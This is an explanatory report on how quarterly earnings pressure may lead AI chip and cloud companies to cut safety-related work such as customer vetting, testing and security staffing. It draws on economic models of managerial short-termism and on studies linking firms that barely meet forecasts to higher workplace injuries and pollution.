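# Quarterly earnings pressure and safety decisions at AI cloud and chip companies

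## The firms, the quarterly cycle and four decisions that affect safety

AI infrastructure firms design, make or rent out the chips, servers and data centres used to train and run advanced AI. Most of this computing power comes from companies listed on a stock exchange, which publish their results every three months. If the results fall short of investors' expectations, a company can lose billions in market value. Managers who want to avoid that may change how they run the business, and some of those changes could affect safety. The four decisions that matter most are how the firm allocates its capacity, how it prices its services, how it vets customers and when it releases products.

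The evidence on how earnings pressure affects these four decisions is mostly indirect. Economists have studied earnings pressure for decades, but largely in other industries, and nobody appears to have measured its effect on these decisions at AI infrastructure firms. The other sources are theory and the public record, which shows what AI firms did more often than why they did it.

### Who supplies the computing power

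The supply chain starts with chip designers, which pay other companies to make their processors. The largest, Nvidia, trades on Nasdaq and reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Chip manufacturers turn the designs into chips. The leading one, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), trades in Taipei and New York. Server makers such as Dell, which is also listed, then build the chips into machines.

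Hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, buy those machines by the hundreds of thousands. The main examples are Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent), which all trade on Nasdaq. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) also counts Meta and Oracle, among others. Meta uses most of its computing power itself, so the label is not limited to companies that rent computing power to outsiders.

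Smaller AI clouds specialise in renting out AI chips. CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN are listed on Nasdaq (Prior, 2026, *Anthropic's Record $81.3B IPO*). Lambda is still private, but *Lambda is raising up to $3bn before an IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that it plans to list in 2027. These firms are no longer marginal. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing, puts Nvidia's data-centre sales to hyperscalers at $60.1 billion in the latest quarter. Sales to AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses were $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier.

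The companies that develop AI models are mostly customers of this industry, though the two groups overlap. Microsoft builds its own models, and the rocket company SpaceX sells computing power to the AI developer Anthropic. SpaceX listed in June 2026 and Anthropic followed on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI remains private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Estrada for *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026) that the company would not rush to list. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the expected date has moved to 2027.

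### One quarter, from guidance to share price

Microsoft's quarter from July to September 2026 illustrates the cycle. US rules require listed companies to report every quarter, although there is a plan to make quarterly reports optional. Guidance, a company's public forecast of its own results, is already voluntary. On a call with analysts on 29 July, four weeks into the quarter, Microsoft (2026) gave ranges for revenue and costs and an expected growth rate for Azure, its cloud business. Analysts at banks and brokerages publish their own predictions, and the average of these is the consensus forecast. Microsoft published its results on 28 October in its *FY27 Q1* earnings release. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) compared them with the consensus, and *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) did the same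 for capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings.

| | Guidance, 29 July | Consensus forecast | Result, 28 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $89.85–90.95bn | $90.69bn | $92.28bn |
| Adjusted earnings per share | No direct figure | $4.73 | $4.89 |
| Azure revenue | Growth of about 45% | $32.32bn | $33.17bn (growth of 48%) |
| Capital expenditure | Over $50bn | Higher than the result | $45.2bn |

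Microsoft's July guidance contained no figure for earnings per share, but its ranges for revenue, costs and tax imply between $4.62 and $4.77, based on roughly 7.45 billion shares. The analyst consensus of $4.73 falls within that range, so a company helps set the estimate that its results are later judged against.

Microsoft beat the consensus estimate by 16 cents a share. Researchers pay closer attention to "just-meeting" firms, whose earnings per share equal the consensus or beat it by two cents or less, because a small spending cut could have determined whether they met it. At Microsoft, two cents a share is about $150 million after tax, or a little under $190 million before tax. That is roughly 1% of what the company had planned to spend on research, sales and administration in the quarter. A manager could save that much without closing anything an outsider would notice.

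After the results, executives take questions from analysts. On the July call, each analyst could ask one question. The first four analysts asked about customers' choice of AI models, capacity limits, the danger of overbuilding while component prices were rising, and sales of the Copilot assistant. Executives also give guidance for the next quarter.

Shares often move within minutes of an earnings report. Wheatley reported that Microsoft rose about 4% in after-hours trading, while 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gave 2.9%. These early moves are a weak guide to investors' final view. Share prices also reflect much besides earnings. Nvidia beat forecasts in November and rose more than 2% after hours, but Oreskovic (2026), in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*, noted that the stock had lost over 36% in a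 month that included the resignation of its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang.

Good earnings do not guarantee a rise in the share price, either. Alphabet's cloud revenue grew by 82% in the second quarter of 2026, far above forecasts, but its shares fell more than 7% in a day (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026, *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending*). The company had raised its planned capital expenditure for the year to as much as $205 billion, and its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) had turned negative for the first time since it listed in 2004. One fund manager described investors' attitude to such spending as "now it is the less the better". Investors were therefore putting pressure on companies over cash as well as profit.

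A fall like that reduces executives' pay, because listed technology companies pay senior managers largely in shares that they receive over several years. An executive who is due to receive $20 million of shares loses $1.4 million when the price drops by 7%.

A lower share price can also raise the cost of capital, which is the return that investors demand. A firm that wants to raise $1 billion must issue 10 million new shares at $100 each, but about 10.75 million at $93, which leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the company. Lenders may also ask for higher interest. This matters more to firms that need outside money. In the quarter to June, Microsoft's operations generated $55.4 billion in cash, and the company paid $35.8 billion for property and equipment, so it could build without raising money. Smaller cloud companies don't have that much spare cash. Stanciuc (2026), in *Lambda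 inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal*, described how Lambda borrowed about $1 billion for chips that Microsoft will lease. Lambda has no daily share price to defend, but it must satisfy lenders and prepare for a listing, so even a private firm can face financial pressure.

### Which spending hurts this quarter

When a firm buys chips, it pays at once, but the cost reduces its profit gradually. Accountants spread the cost over the years in which the firm expects to use the chips, and each period's share is called depreciation. But the firm generally deducts salaries from profit in the quarter in which the staff do the work. The table below compares some invented purchases, assuming that each asset goes into use on the first day of the quarter, loses value evenly over its useful life and is worth nothing at the end of it.

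| Spending | Cash paid | Charge against this quarter's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips with a five-year life | $1bn | $50m |
| A building with a 15-year life | $1bn | $16.7m |
| The same building with a 25-year life | $1bn | $10m |
| Three months' pay for security and customer-vetting staff | $50m | $50m |

The staff cost one-twentieth as much cash as the chips but reduce this quarter's profit by the same amount. The chips also bring in rent, while the staff's value comes mostly from preventing problems. A manager short of a profit target therefore gains more profit per dollar by cutting people, testing or maintenance than by cancelling chips. Safety spending on secure hardware avoids this problem because firms depreciate the hardware like any other equipment.

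Depreciation offers only temporary relief. A firm that buys $1 billion of these chips every quarter takes a charge of $50 million in the first quarter, $100 million in the second, and the full $1 billion from the twentieth onwards. The mix of assets determines how fast this happens. In the quarter to June, about two thirds of Microsoft's capital expenditure went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. The reported share for the next quarter was about 75%.

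Expected lifetimes are also a matter of judgement. In July 2026 Microsoft extended the estimated life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years, citing its operating history. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected only a minimal benefit to that year's operating income. The change had a larger effect on the company's capital expenditure forecast for calendar 2026, which dropped to about $175 billion because more of its future leases now fall into a category that capital expenditure excludes. Its investment plans had not otherwise changed. Analysts have to rule out this kind of reclassification before they can read a fall in capital expenditure as a response to investors.

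Contracted backlog provides a similar cushion for revenue. It is revenue that customers have signed for but the company has not yet earned, and company filings call it remaining performance obligation. Microsoft's commercial backlog stood at $677 billion at the end of September 2026. Anthropic, for example, has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing power between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses that power, Herrera reported. Spread evenly, that is about $1.7 billion a quarter, or just under 2% of Microsoft's current quarterly revenue. A large backlog makes future quarters easier to predict and should reduce the temptation to chase a marginal sale. But it also commits the firm to deliver capacity, and its value depends on customers' ability to meet their commitments.

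### Four decisions

Capacity is the most direct trade-off. A cloud company that builds its own AI models can use chips to test those models for dangerous behaviour, which improves its chances of finding a fault before the public does, or it can rent the same chips out. Hood told analysts in July that demand exceeded supply and that Microsoft had "quickly monetized" the extra capacity it brought online during the quarter. When demand exceeds supply, a firm can easily see the revenue it gives up by holding chips back.

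Pricing determines which protections come with the basic service. If a cloud firm charges extra for detailed activity logs, some customers will do without them and take longer to notice an intruder. Part of the harm then falls on people who had no say in the purchase but whose records those customers hold.

Customer vetting means checking who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with chips or computing power. A thorough check can stop criminal groups, or front companies for sanctioned buyers, from getting either, and Heim and colleagues have proposed making such checks a legal duty for cloud providers. A cloud provider with idle machines loses nearly the whole fee when it refuses a customer, because its chips depreciate whether or not anyone rents them. A provider with a waiting list loses very little, because the next customer takes the place. Pressure to relax vetting should therefore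 be weaker during the present shortage than in a glut.

Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China in its forecast for the quarter to January 2027, according to secwatch.observer. When a company leaves uncertain sales out of its forecast, it has one less reason to rush them, because it doesn't need them to meet the forecast.

Release timing covers chips, cloud services and, increasingly, AI systems themselves. In the quarter to June, Microsoft announced more than a dozen models and introduced Autopilots, agents that work for long periods without supervision. Delaying such a product by a few weeks gives testers time to find faults but may push the first sales into the next quarter. Delays can also reduce safety, since a late security fix leaves customers exposed.

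Prices and launch dates are usually public, but firms seldom disclose which customers they refused, how much computing power they gave to safety testing or what launch date they first planned. Without that information, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the earnings calendar changed a decision.

### Costs that return to the firm and costs that do not

Suppose a security measure costs $10 million today and prevents an expected loss of $30 million in three years. If the firm would bear that loss, through cancelled contracts or repairs, the measure is a good investment, because at a 10% discount rate the avoided loss is worth about $22.5 million today. A manager who cares only about this quarter may refuse because the measure cuts profit by $10 million. This is short-termism, which means giving up long-run value to improve current results or the current share price. The firm's long-term shareholders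 would want it to spend the money, since refusing only defers a cost that the firm will eventually bear.

If the same $30 million instead fell on strangers, such as the victims of a fraud that a badly vetted customer ran on rented servers, and nobody ever traced it back to the cloud company, it would be an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the company and so does not appear in its profits. Even a firm with perfectly patient shareholders and no quarterly reports would still save the $10 million, unless its managers were willing to give up profit for others' sake.

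Real incidents usually combine costs that the firm bears later with costs that fall on others. A breach can cost a cloud firm some contracts and cost its customers' customers much more, and a fine or a lawsuit can shift part of their losses back onto the firm. The choice of remedy depends on the proportions. Longer reporting periods or pay tied to long-term results could lead a firm to take deferred costs seriously, but they give it no new reason to count losses it will never have to pay.

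## Theory: why managers might sacrifice safety for the current share price

The $10 million security measure in the earlier example would save a firm $22.5 million in today's money. If investors learned that a manager had refused it, they should value the firm at $12.5 million less than if the manager had approved it, and the share price should fall that day instead of three years later. A manager who cares about the share price therefore has a reason to approve the measure. The economist Michael Jensen made a similar argument in 1986. In his view, managers neglect the long run mainly when they own few shares and their pay rewards accounting profit, or when they misunderstand how investors value companies.

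Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, reached the opposite conclusion, that the more managers care about today's share price, the more they damage the firm, even if investors are rational and make no systematic mistakes. The conclusions differ because investors usually see only the profit and don't learn that the manager refused the measure.

### Stein's model: shifting earnings forward

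Earnings in the model have a lasting part, which drifts up or down unpredictably, and a temporary part, such as profit from a one-off order. Nobody can observe the two separately, so investors estimate the lasting part from total earnings. When earnings rise by a dollar, investors raise their forecast for every later period by some fraction of that dollar.

Managers can raise this period's earnings at the expense of later earnings. Stein describes this as borrowing at a bad interest rate, because the firm sells an asset too early or skips a project that would have earned more than investors require. The firm gives up the least valuable projects first, so each additional dollar of current earnings costs more in future earnings than the last. Investors cannot tell how much of the reported earnings came at the expense of later periods.

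But investors understand the manager's incentives. They work out how much a manager in that position would shift and subtract it from the reported figure, so their estimate is correct on average. The manager cannot change what they subtract, so if the manager shifts less than they expect, the firm looks weaker than it is and its share price falls. The manager therefore shifts the expected amount, which doesn't raise the price, and the firm bears the cost. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would do better if managers shifted nothing and investors expected nothing, but managers would then have a reason to start, because shifting would raise the price.

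A simplified example with invented numbers makes the size of the effect easier to see. Suppose a manager gives weight w to today's share value and 1−w to long-run value. Each dollar of shifted earnings raises today's value by m dollars if investors' expectations stay the same. Shifting b million dollars destroys b²/2k million of long-run value, where a higher k means that shifting is cheaper. The manager chooses b to maximise

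w × m × b − (1−w) × b²/2k

Another dollar is worth shifting until its benefit, wm, equals its cost, (1−w)b/k. Rearranging gives b = kwm/(1−w).

With w = 0.2, m = 4 and k = 10, the manager shifts $10 million and the firm loses $5 million. If the manager does this by cutting $10 million from spending on security staff, later breaches cost the firm $15 million in today's money. With w = 0.1, the amount shifted falls to about $4.4 million and the loss to about $1 million. Halving the weight on today's price cuts the loss by about four fifths, because the loss grows with the square of the amount shifted.

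Modest assumptions give m a value of 4. If a one-dollar rise in earnings leads investors to add 30 cents to their forecast for every later year, and they discount the future at 10% a year, the share value rises by $3. Shareholders also receive the dollar itself, which brings the total to $4.

The table shows the manager's payoff in millions of dollars when w is 0.2. It leaves out the drop in share price that would occur if investors expected the same waste in later years, which would lower both figures in the right-hand column equally.

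| | Investors expect no shifting | Investors expect a $10m shift |
|---|---|---|
| Manager shifts nothing | 0 | −8 |
| Manager shifts $10m | +4 | −4 |

The manager gains 4 by shifting, whatever investors expect. The two sides end up at −4, although 0 was possible. At that point, the manager turns down any hidden one-year project that returns less than 120%, while shareholders would accept a return of 10%.

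This calculation leaves out harm to outsiders. If customers' customers bear part of the damage from a breach, the firm loses less by cutting security, which has the same effect as a higher k. At k = 20, the manager would shift $20 million. Setting w to zero would stop the shifting, but the calculation would still leave out the harm to outsiders.

### Which firms and which spending

Managers may put more weight on the current share price if they fear a takeover at that price, if their pay depends on it, or if the firm needs to issue shares. Stein expects more pressure at firms that lack the cash to fund their own investments, so smaller AI clouds should face more of it than Microsoft.

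But m may be lower at young firms. Investors learn little from the current profit of a company whose future depends on unfinished products, and Stein repeats a money manager's joke that analysts of high-tech start-ups don't worry about current earnings until they turn positive. Investors in a young AI cloud may pay more attention to its contracted backlog. The manager would then be tempted to sign doubtful customers before the quarter ends, and would have less to gain from cutting staff.

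The model applies only to spending that outsiders cannot separate from ordinary costs. For example, they cannot easily tell whether higher staff costs reflect waste or better service that will keep customers loyal, whereas they can easily identify a new factory. Stein also counts low prices as a hidden investment, since a firm may accept less profit now to win customers who will later find it hard to leave. A short-sighted manager therefore charges too much. Cloud firms under pressure might likewise be slow to include security features in the basic price if the reward is customer loyalty several years later.

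Stein offers one suggestive case from the chip industry. Analog Devices, a listed company, set up a subsidiary in 1980 to finance small technology firms. Analog's income statement at first excluded these firms' continuing profits and losses, but a 1985 change in accounting standards forced Analog to include their expenses, which averaged 18% of its profits over the next three years. The subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then recovered to $6.1 million in 1987, while Analog's in-house research kept growing. The timing fits the theory, but disappointing results at the small firms could also explain the drop.

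### How often firms report

*How Frequent Financial Reporting Causes Managerial Short-Termism* (Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues, 2012) examines whether the reporting schedule matters, a question Stein did not address. In its model, a manager can invest in a short-term project, a long-term project or nothing. The two projects cost the same, and the long-term one is worth more in both good and bad conditions. Its only drawback is that it tends to bring in less cash in the first period, though by the end of the second it has usually brought in more in total than the short-term project. Investors can see that the firm has invested but not which project it chose. Some shareholders will sell after the first period and the rest after the second, and the manager tries to serve them all.

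Suppose a cloud firm can launch a service now and earn $60 million this quarter and $40 million next quarter, or spend a few weeks fixing security flaws first and earn $40 million and then $80 million. If the firm reported every half-year, investors would see $100 million for the early launch and $120 million for the later one, so the manager would fix the flaws first. With quarterly reports, investors would initially see either $60 million or $40 million, and if they saw $40 million, they could not tell whether a security delay or weak demand was the cause. If enough shareholders planned to sell after that first report, the manager would launch early.

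Gigler and colleagues prove that impatient shareholders lead a manager to pick the short-term project only if investors know less than the manager does. Reports also have benefits. Without any, investors in the model learn nothing from a firm's decision to invest, so they value every project as an average one. The model assumes that the average project loses money, so firms invest in nothing. Frequent reports deter managers from starting bad projects more than infrequent ones do, so they are better when shareholders are patient. When shareholders are impatient, frequent reports are better only if this deterrence is worth more than the value lost when managers choose short-term projects.

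Half-yearly reporting protects the long-term project in this model only because the project catches up before the second report. Many safety measures take years to pay off, and preventing a breach adds no visible revenue. For such measures, moving from quarterly to half-yearly reports would remove little of the pressure.

Gigler and colleagues also doubt that pay contracts can solve the problem. A contract that rewards long-term cash flow would reassure future investors, but current shareholders would then want the manager to exploit that trust. Because this objection depends on shareholders being impatient, it is weaker when only the manager is.

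### Tasks that nobody measures

Pressure from investors reaches most employees as targets and bonuses. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why rewarding one task can harm another. If schools pay teachers by test scores, teachers may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. A factory worker whose pay depends on output may take less care of the machines.

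The effect of a bonus depends on how much effort it draws away from other work. When the employer can measure the first task exactly and the second not at all, the best bonus rate in their model is

B₁ − s × B₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and s is the effort lost from the unmeasured task for each extra unit spent on the measured one. Suppose an extra hour of selling computing power is worth $100, an hour of customer vetting is worth $150, and each extra hour of selling means half an hour less vetting. The right bonus is $25 an hour, far below the $100 that the sale seems to justify, because $75 worth of vetting is lost. If an hour of vetting were worth more than $200, the firm should pay no sales bonus.

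However, the employer counts only the value to itself. If vetting mostly protects strangers, the firm might value an hour of it at $20 and pay a sales bonus of $90, and better contract design cannot make the firm count the benefit to strangers.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be best even when the employer can measure part of the work well. This happens when workers can freely shift effort between tasks and the job has no value if they neglect the unmeasured one. Another solution is to put the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. A cloud company could do this by separating vetting staff from sales staff and paying the vetting staff no commission.

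Aghion and Stein (2008) apply the same reasoning to a whole company, treating its choice between growth and profit margins as a multitask problem in which investors' emphasis can change over time. An AI cloud whose investors reward growth may keep a large security team and still accept customers it should refuse. If investors start to reward margins instead, the security team becomes an easier target for cuts.

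### When short-term aims cause too much investment

Concern for the share price can increase spending as well as reduce it. Bebchuk and Stole (1993), in *Do Short-Term Objectives Lead to Under- or Overinvestment in Long-Term Projects?*, found that firms invest too little in long-run projects when investors cannot observe the amount invested, and too much when investors can observe the amount but not how productive the investment is. In the second case, investors may read high spending as a sign of good opportunities, because companies with good opportunities have reason to invest more than others. Managers then spend more to create that impression.

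Both distortions could occur in the same AI infrastructure firm. Every quarterly report shows capital expenditure on data centres, but the returns take years. Spending on customer vetting or internal testing is rarely reported as a separate figure. A manager trying to impress investors might therefore buy too many chips and hire too few people to check who uses them. If the firm overbuilds, idle machines make it more expensive to turn a customer away.

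This prediction holds only while investors welcome the spending. Alphabet's shares fell in 2026 after it raised its investment plans, so managers cannot rely on a favourable reaction. Under the same theory, a company that publishes the size of its safety budget, but little about what the budget achieves, could spend too much on visible measures such as certificates and reports and still miss serious faults.

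### The case that share prices already reflect long-run value

Defenders of the stock market argue that shareholders can profit from a company's investment before it pays off. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* gives the example of a company that modernises its equipment. If investors recognise the benefit, the share price rises at once, and even shareholders who sell soon afterwards gain.

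Some evidence suggests that investors value long-term investment. John McConnell and Chris Muscarella found in 1985 that share prices outside the oil industry tended to rise when firms announced more investment. Investors also pay high prices for start-ups that lose money while developing products. Stein replies that neither fact rules out short-termism. If managers approve only exceptionally profitable projects, each announcement is very good news, and the share price should rise even though they have rejected many other worthwhile projects. Start-ups are a special case because their current earnings contain so little information.

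Market pressure can also prevent waste. Jensen argued that managers with spare cash may spend it on what they personally want, and that the threat of a takeover restrains them. This matters in an industry that could overbuild. But investors cannot see everything a manager does, so their pressure also affects useful spending, such as a testing team that may look like overhead to them.

The evidence for large losses is weaker than the theory might suggest. Lucian Bebchuk, who co-wrote the 1993 model, later argued in *Harvard Business Review* that warnings about short-termism were "short on empirical evidence or economic logic" (quoted in Smithers, 2021, *Short-termism*). Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2026), in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, agree that convincing large-scale evidence of big losses in long-term value remains limited. They also argue that when a firm's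 share price falls for a temporary reason, its manager may cut research to raise earnings and show that the business is healthy. The cut is informative because a firm with lasting problems finds it harder to copy.

Researchers tested the idea using a US scandal in 2003, when savers withdrew money from mutual funds under investigation for illegal trading. The funds' selling pushed down the shares of companies that had nothing to do with the scandal. Among the companies most exposed to these funds, those that met or narrowly beat forecasts by cutting research had better returns over the next twelve quarters than similar firms. This weakens the claim that every such cut harms shareholders. It provides little evidence about cuts to safety, because share returns leave out most harm to other people. The firms in the researchers' model also still invest less than they would if they had nothing to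 prove.

The efficient-market argument also has theoretical limits. In *The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis*, Hellwig (2026) notes that efficient markets align shareholder value with value to society only when there is no market power and there are no externalities. Advanced chips and cloud services don't fit either condition well. Hellwig also shows that if share prices differ even slightly from underlying value, decisions generally become short-termist, although everyone in the model is rational and forward-looking. Prices overreact to news, so shareholders who plan to sell invest too much at first and may later close a worthwhile project when the market turns pessimistic.

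The efficient-market reply is therefore most convincing for costs that the firm will bear and investors can see. It is weaker for hidden costs, and it gives no reason to expect a firm to pay for harm to others.

### Predictions to test

If these models describe real firms, managers under pressure will cut work that investors cannot see, such as maintenance, testing and customer checks, before they cut spending on chips and buildings. Equal cuts to both would be evidence against the theory. Stein warned that company accounts are a poor way to test it, because managers have the least reason to cut the items that accounts show most clearly. Researchers need other records, such as those on workplace injuries and pollution.

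Cuts should also cluster at firms whose earnings are close to the consensus forecast. Stein's model predicts this only with an added assumption, for example that missing the forecast by a cent causes an unusually large fall in the price. Otherwise, every extra dollar of earnings has the same effect on the price, so a firm shifts the same amount whether it is one cent short or ten cents ahead. The signalling model of Aghamolla and colleagues offers another reason for the clustering, which is that strong firms can impress investors without cutting anything. In their data, a one-standard-deviation increase in ownership by the troubled funds made a firm 16.4 percentage points more likely to meet or narrowly beat its forecast by cutting research, compared with an average rate of 11.2%. At the most exposed firms, cuts were associated with beating the forecast narrowly, but not with beating it by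 more than three cents a share.

Close monitoring should reduce safety cuts if the monitors have the right information. Stein suggests that Japanese managers worried less about share prices partly because the banks that financed their firms were well informed. Gigler and colleagues cite a European study by Jürgen Ernstberger and co-authors, which found that firms reporting quarterly made more short-sighted operating decisions than those reporting half-yearly, especially where analysts paid them little attention. Reporting profit more often does not provide the monitoring needed, because investors still cannot see how the firm earned the profit. *The Horizon of Investors' Information and Corporate Investment* (Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard, 2023) found that firms with long-term projects invested more when investors' long-term information improved. For an AI infrastructure firm, that would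 mean information about whether its testing and vetting are effective, which quarterly earnings figures do not provide.

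## Surveys and studies of firms that barely meet forecasts

Theory predicts that managers who are close to missing a forecast will cut work that investors cannot see. Researchers have tested this by asking executives what they would do, and by comparing injuries, pollution and product faults at firms that barely met their forecasts with those at other firms.

### What finance executives said they would do

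For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, in late 2003. They emailed 3,174 members of a professional organisation and left paper forms on the chairs at a New York conference. Executives from 401 firms replied, a response rate of about 10%. Most of the results cover the 312 firms that were clearly publicly traded.

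One question described a quarter in which the company "might come in below the desired earnings target" and asked which of nine steps, all within accounting rules, the company might take. The table gives the share of respondents who agreed with each of four of these steps.

| Step the company might take | All listed firms | Listed technology firms | Private firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance | 79.9% | 90.0% | 86.4% |
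| Delay a new project, even at a small cost in value | 55.3% | 71.8% | 59.1% |
| Give customers incentives to buy more this quarter | 39.1% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Change accounting assumptions | 7.9% | 12.8% | 13.6% |

The first row is less damning than it looks because it counts companies that would cancel an advertising campaign together with those that would skip maintenance. None of the nine steps mentioned safety. The technology column covers only about 40 firms, mainly in software and biotechnology.

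Only 46 private firms took part, but they were about as willing to cut spending as the listed ones, so the stock market cannot be the only source of the pressure. One finance chief at a private firm with large bank loans said that earnings had to be smooth to keep the bank from getting nervous.

Another question isolated the effect of the forecast. Executives estimated the chance that the company would start a project that returned 16% a year, when its capital cost 12%, but reduced current earnings by ten cents a share. Analysts expected $1.90. If the company was heading for $2.00, and could therefore start the project and still meet the forecast, the average estimate was 80%. If it was heading for $1.90, the average fell to 59%. It fell only slightly further, to 55% and then 52%, when the company was going to miss the forecast anyway. Three quarters of the total drop therefore came when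 the project would cause the miss. This supports the extra assumption that Stein's model needs to explain why cuts would cluster at the forecast.

The survey's best-known finding is that 78% of respondents would give up some value for smoother earnings, which is a different goal from meeting a forecast. In all, 52% of respondents would make a small sacrifice, 24% a moderate one and 2% a large one. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal later argued in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006) that companies destroy more value by striving for earnings targets than investors lost in the big frauds of the period. The survey answers alone cannot establish that, because they don't include dollar amounts for "small" or "moderate".

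The researchers also interviewed 20 executives, and 18 acknowledged a trade-off between delivering earnings now and making the best long-run decisions. They mentioned postponing hiring, cancelling software purchases and deferring maintenance. A cloud company could do any of these, and each could weaken its security. One executive explained that auditors can question a firm's accounting but cannot easily challenge an ordinary business decision.

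These answers show only what executives believed they might do, and nine in ten of those approached did not reply. Graham and colleagues found no important differences between early and late replies, which offers some reassurance that the executives who replied were similar to those who didn't. They also suspect that the true figures are higher, since few people like to admit to destroying value. A later survey of financial analysts suggests that such cuts can work because analysts, though they expect companies in general to manage their earnings, have trouble detecting some forms of it at a particular firm.

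### Why researchers study firms that just meet forecasts

More firms report earnings just above the forecast than just below it. If earnings landed around forecasts by chance, about as many firms would miss by a cent as beat by a cent, so the difference suggests that some firms raised their earnings to reach the forecast. Some do this through real earnings management, which means changing operations, such as cutting maintenance, to reach an earnings target.

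A company's share price can fall sharply after a narrow miss. eBay's fell 22% after the company missed the consensus forecast for the fourth quarter of 2004 by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*. One explanation is that investors assume almost any company can find an extra cent or two, so a firm that fails to may have problems it has not revealed.

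Firms that barely meet forecasts may have changed their operations to do so, but many have not. Some are lucky, and others persuade analysts to lower the forecast. Most of the finance chiefs whom Graham and colleagues interviewed said they guided analysts to a number below their internal target.

Including firms that did not cut safety spending dilutes the results. Suppose a quarter of the firms that barely met forecasts cut safety spending and the rest changed nothing. If injuries in the whole group were 12% above normal, they would be 48% above normal at the firms that made the cuts. The method can detect a pattern across hundreds of firms but cannot identify which firms were responsible.

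### Injuries

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injury records with earnings forecasts. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace-safety regulator, collected the records from individual sites such as factories and warehouses. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, the sample covered 868 firms and more than 35,000 establishment-years (one site observed for one year) between 2002 and 2011. The sample excluded financial firms and regulated industries.

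Injury rates were 5% to 15% higher when the parent company just met its forecast, and the researchers summarize the difference as roughly 12%. The median rate was 4.24 cases per 100 employees at firms that just met their forecasts and 3.69 at the others, or about 42 injuries a year instead of 37 at a site with 1,000 workers. The records cover only injuries that required time off or professional medical treatment.

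Caskey and Ozel examined two possible causes, one of which was workload. Output per employee was higher at just-meeting firms, and a 10% increase in output per employee was associated with about 1% more injuries there than at other firms. This relationship is weak, since output per employee would have to more than double to produce a 12% gap in injuries. Either workload explains little of the gap, or output per employee is a poor measure of workload.

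The other possible cause was cuts to safety spending. Companies do not report this spending, so the researchers used unexplained falls in total discretionary spending per employee as a proxy. Among firms that just met forecasts, larger falls were associated with more injuries. This is consistent with managers cutting training and supervision, but the data don't show which budgets they cut.

The pattern was weaker where injuries quickly cost the firm money or where workers could resist collectively. Among firms that barely met forecasts, injury rates were more than 6% lower at sites with a large union presence and 4.8% lower in states with high insurance premiums for workplace injuries. Rates were also lower at firms that relied more on government contracts, since agencies may reject bidders with poor safety records. A cloud provider that could lose government business after a breach has a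 similar reason to protect its security budget.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found in 2020 that sites within easy reach of headquarters normally commit fewer workplace violations than other sites, but commit more when managers are under pressure to meet forecasts. Senior managers who visit often can pass on that pressure as well as enforce the rules.

### Pollution and monitoring

*Meet, beat, and pollute* (Thomas, Yao, Zhang and Zhu, 2022), which UCLA Anderson Review lists among the follow-up research, examines whether US companies release more toxic chemicals when they just meet forecasts. Pollution mostly harms people with no connection to the firm, so it is a closer match than worker injuries for the harm that a badly vetted cloud customer might do.

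The researchers used yearly reports that plants file with the Environmental Protection Agency. The sample covered 559 firms and 4,518 plants from 1994 to 2018, and firms just met their annual forecast in about 12% of the firm-years. The researchers compared each firm with itself in other years, adjusting for its size, sales and investment and for changes affecting its whole industry. Toxic releases were roughly 15% higher when a firm just met its forecast (an increase of 0.137 in the natural logarithm of releases).

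Firms that just met their forecasts polluted more, but firms that beat them comfortably or missed badly did not. This is evidence against strong demand as the explanation, because demand that raised both earnings and pollution should also have raised pollution at firms that beat their forecasts comfortably. Production was not unusually high at firms that just met their forecasts, and their production costs fell relative to sales. The effect was concentrated at firms with mostly variable costs, which managers could reduce quickly.

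Texas Instruments, a chipmaker, illustrates how a company might meet its forecast by spending less on pollution control. In 2009 it just met its forecast, while in the three years before and after it either missed or beat it by more than two cents a share. In 2009 it also released an extra 6.4 tons of hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas that forms when manufacturers etch silicon wafers. Plants commonly remove the gas with scrubbers, which operators can switch off and on again. At an estimated $20.6 million per ton, treating the extra gas would have cost about $132 million before tax, or about ten cents for each of the company's 1.269 billion shares.

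The example shows that the incentive can exist in chip manufacturing and that the sum involved could decide whether a company meets its forecast. It does not prove that Texas Instruments switched anything off. The cost estimate comes from data on another chipmaker, Intel, and the real saving could have been much smaller.

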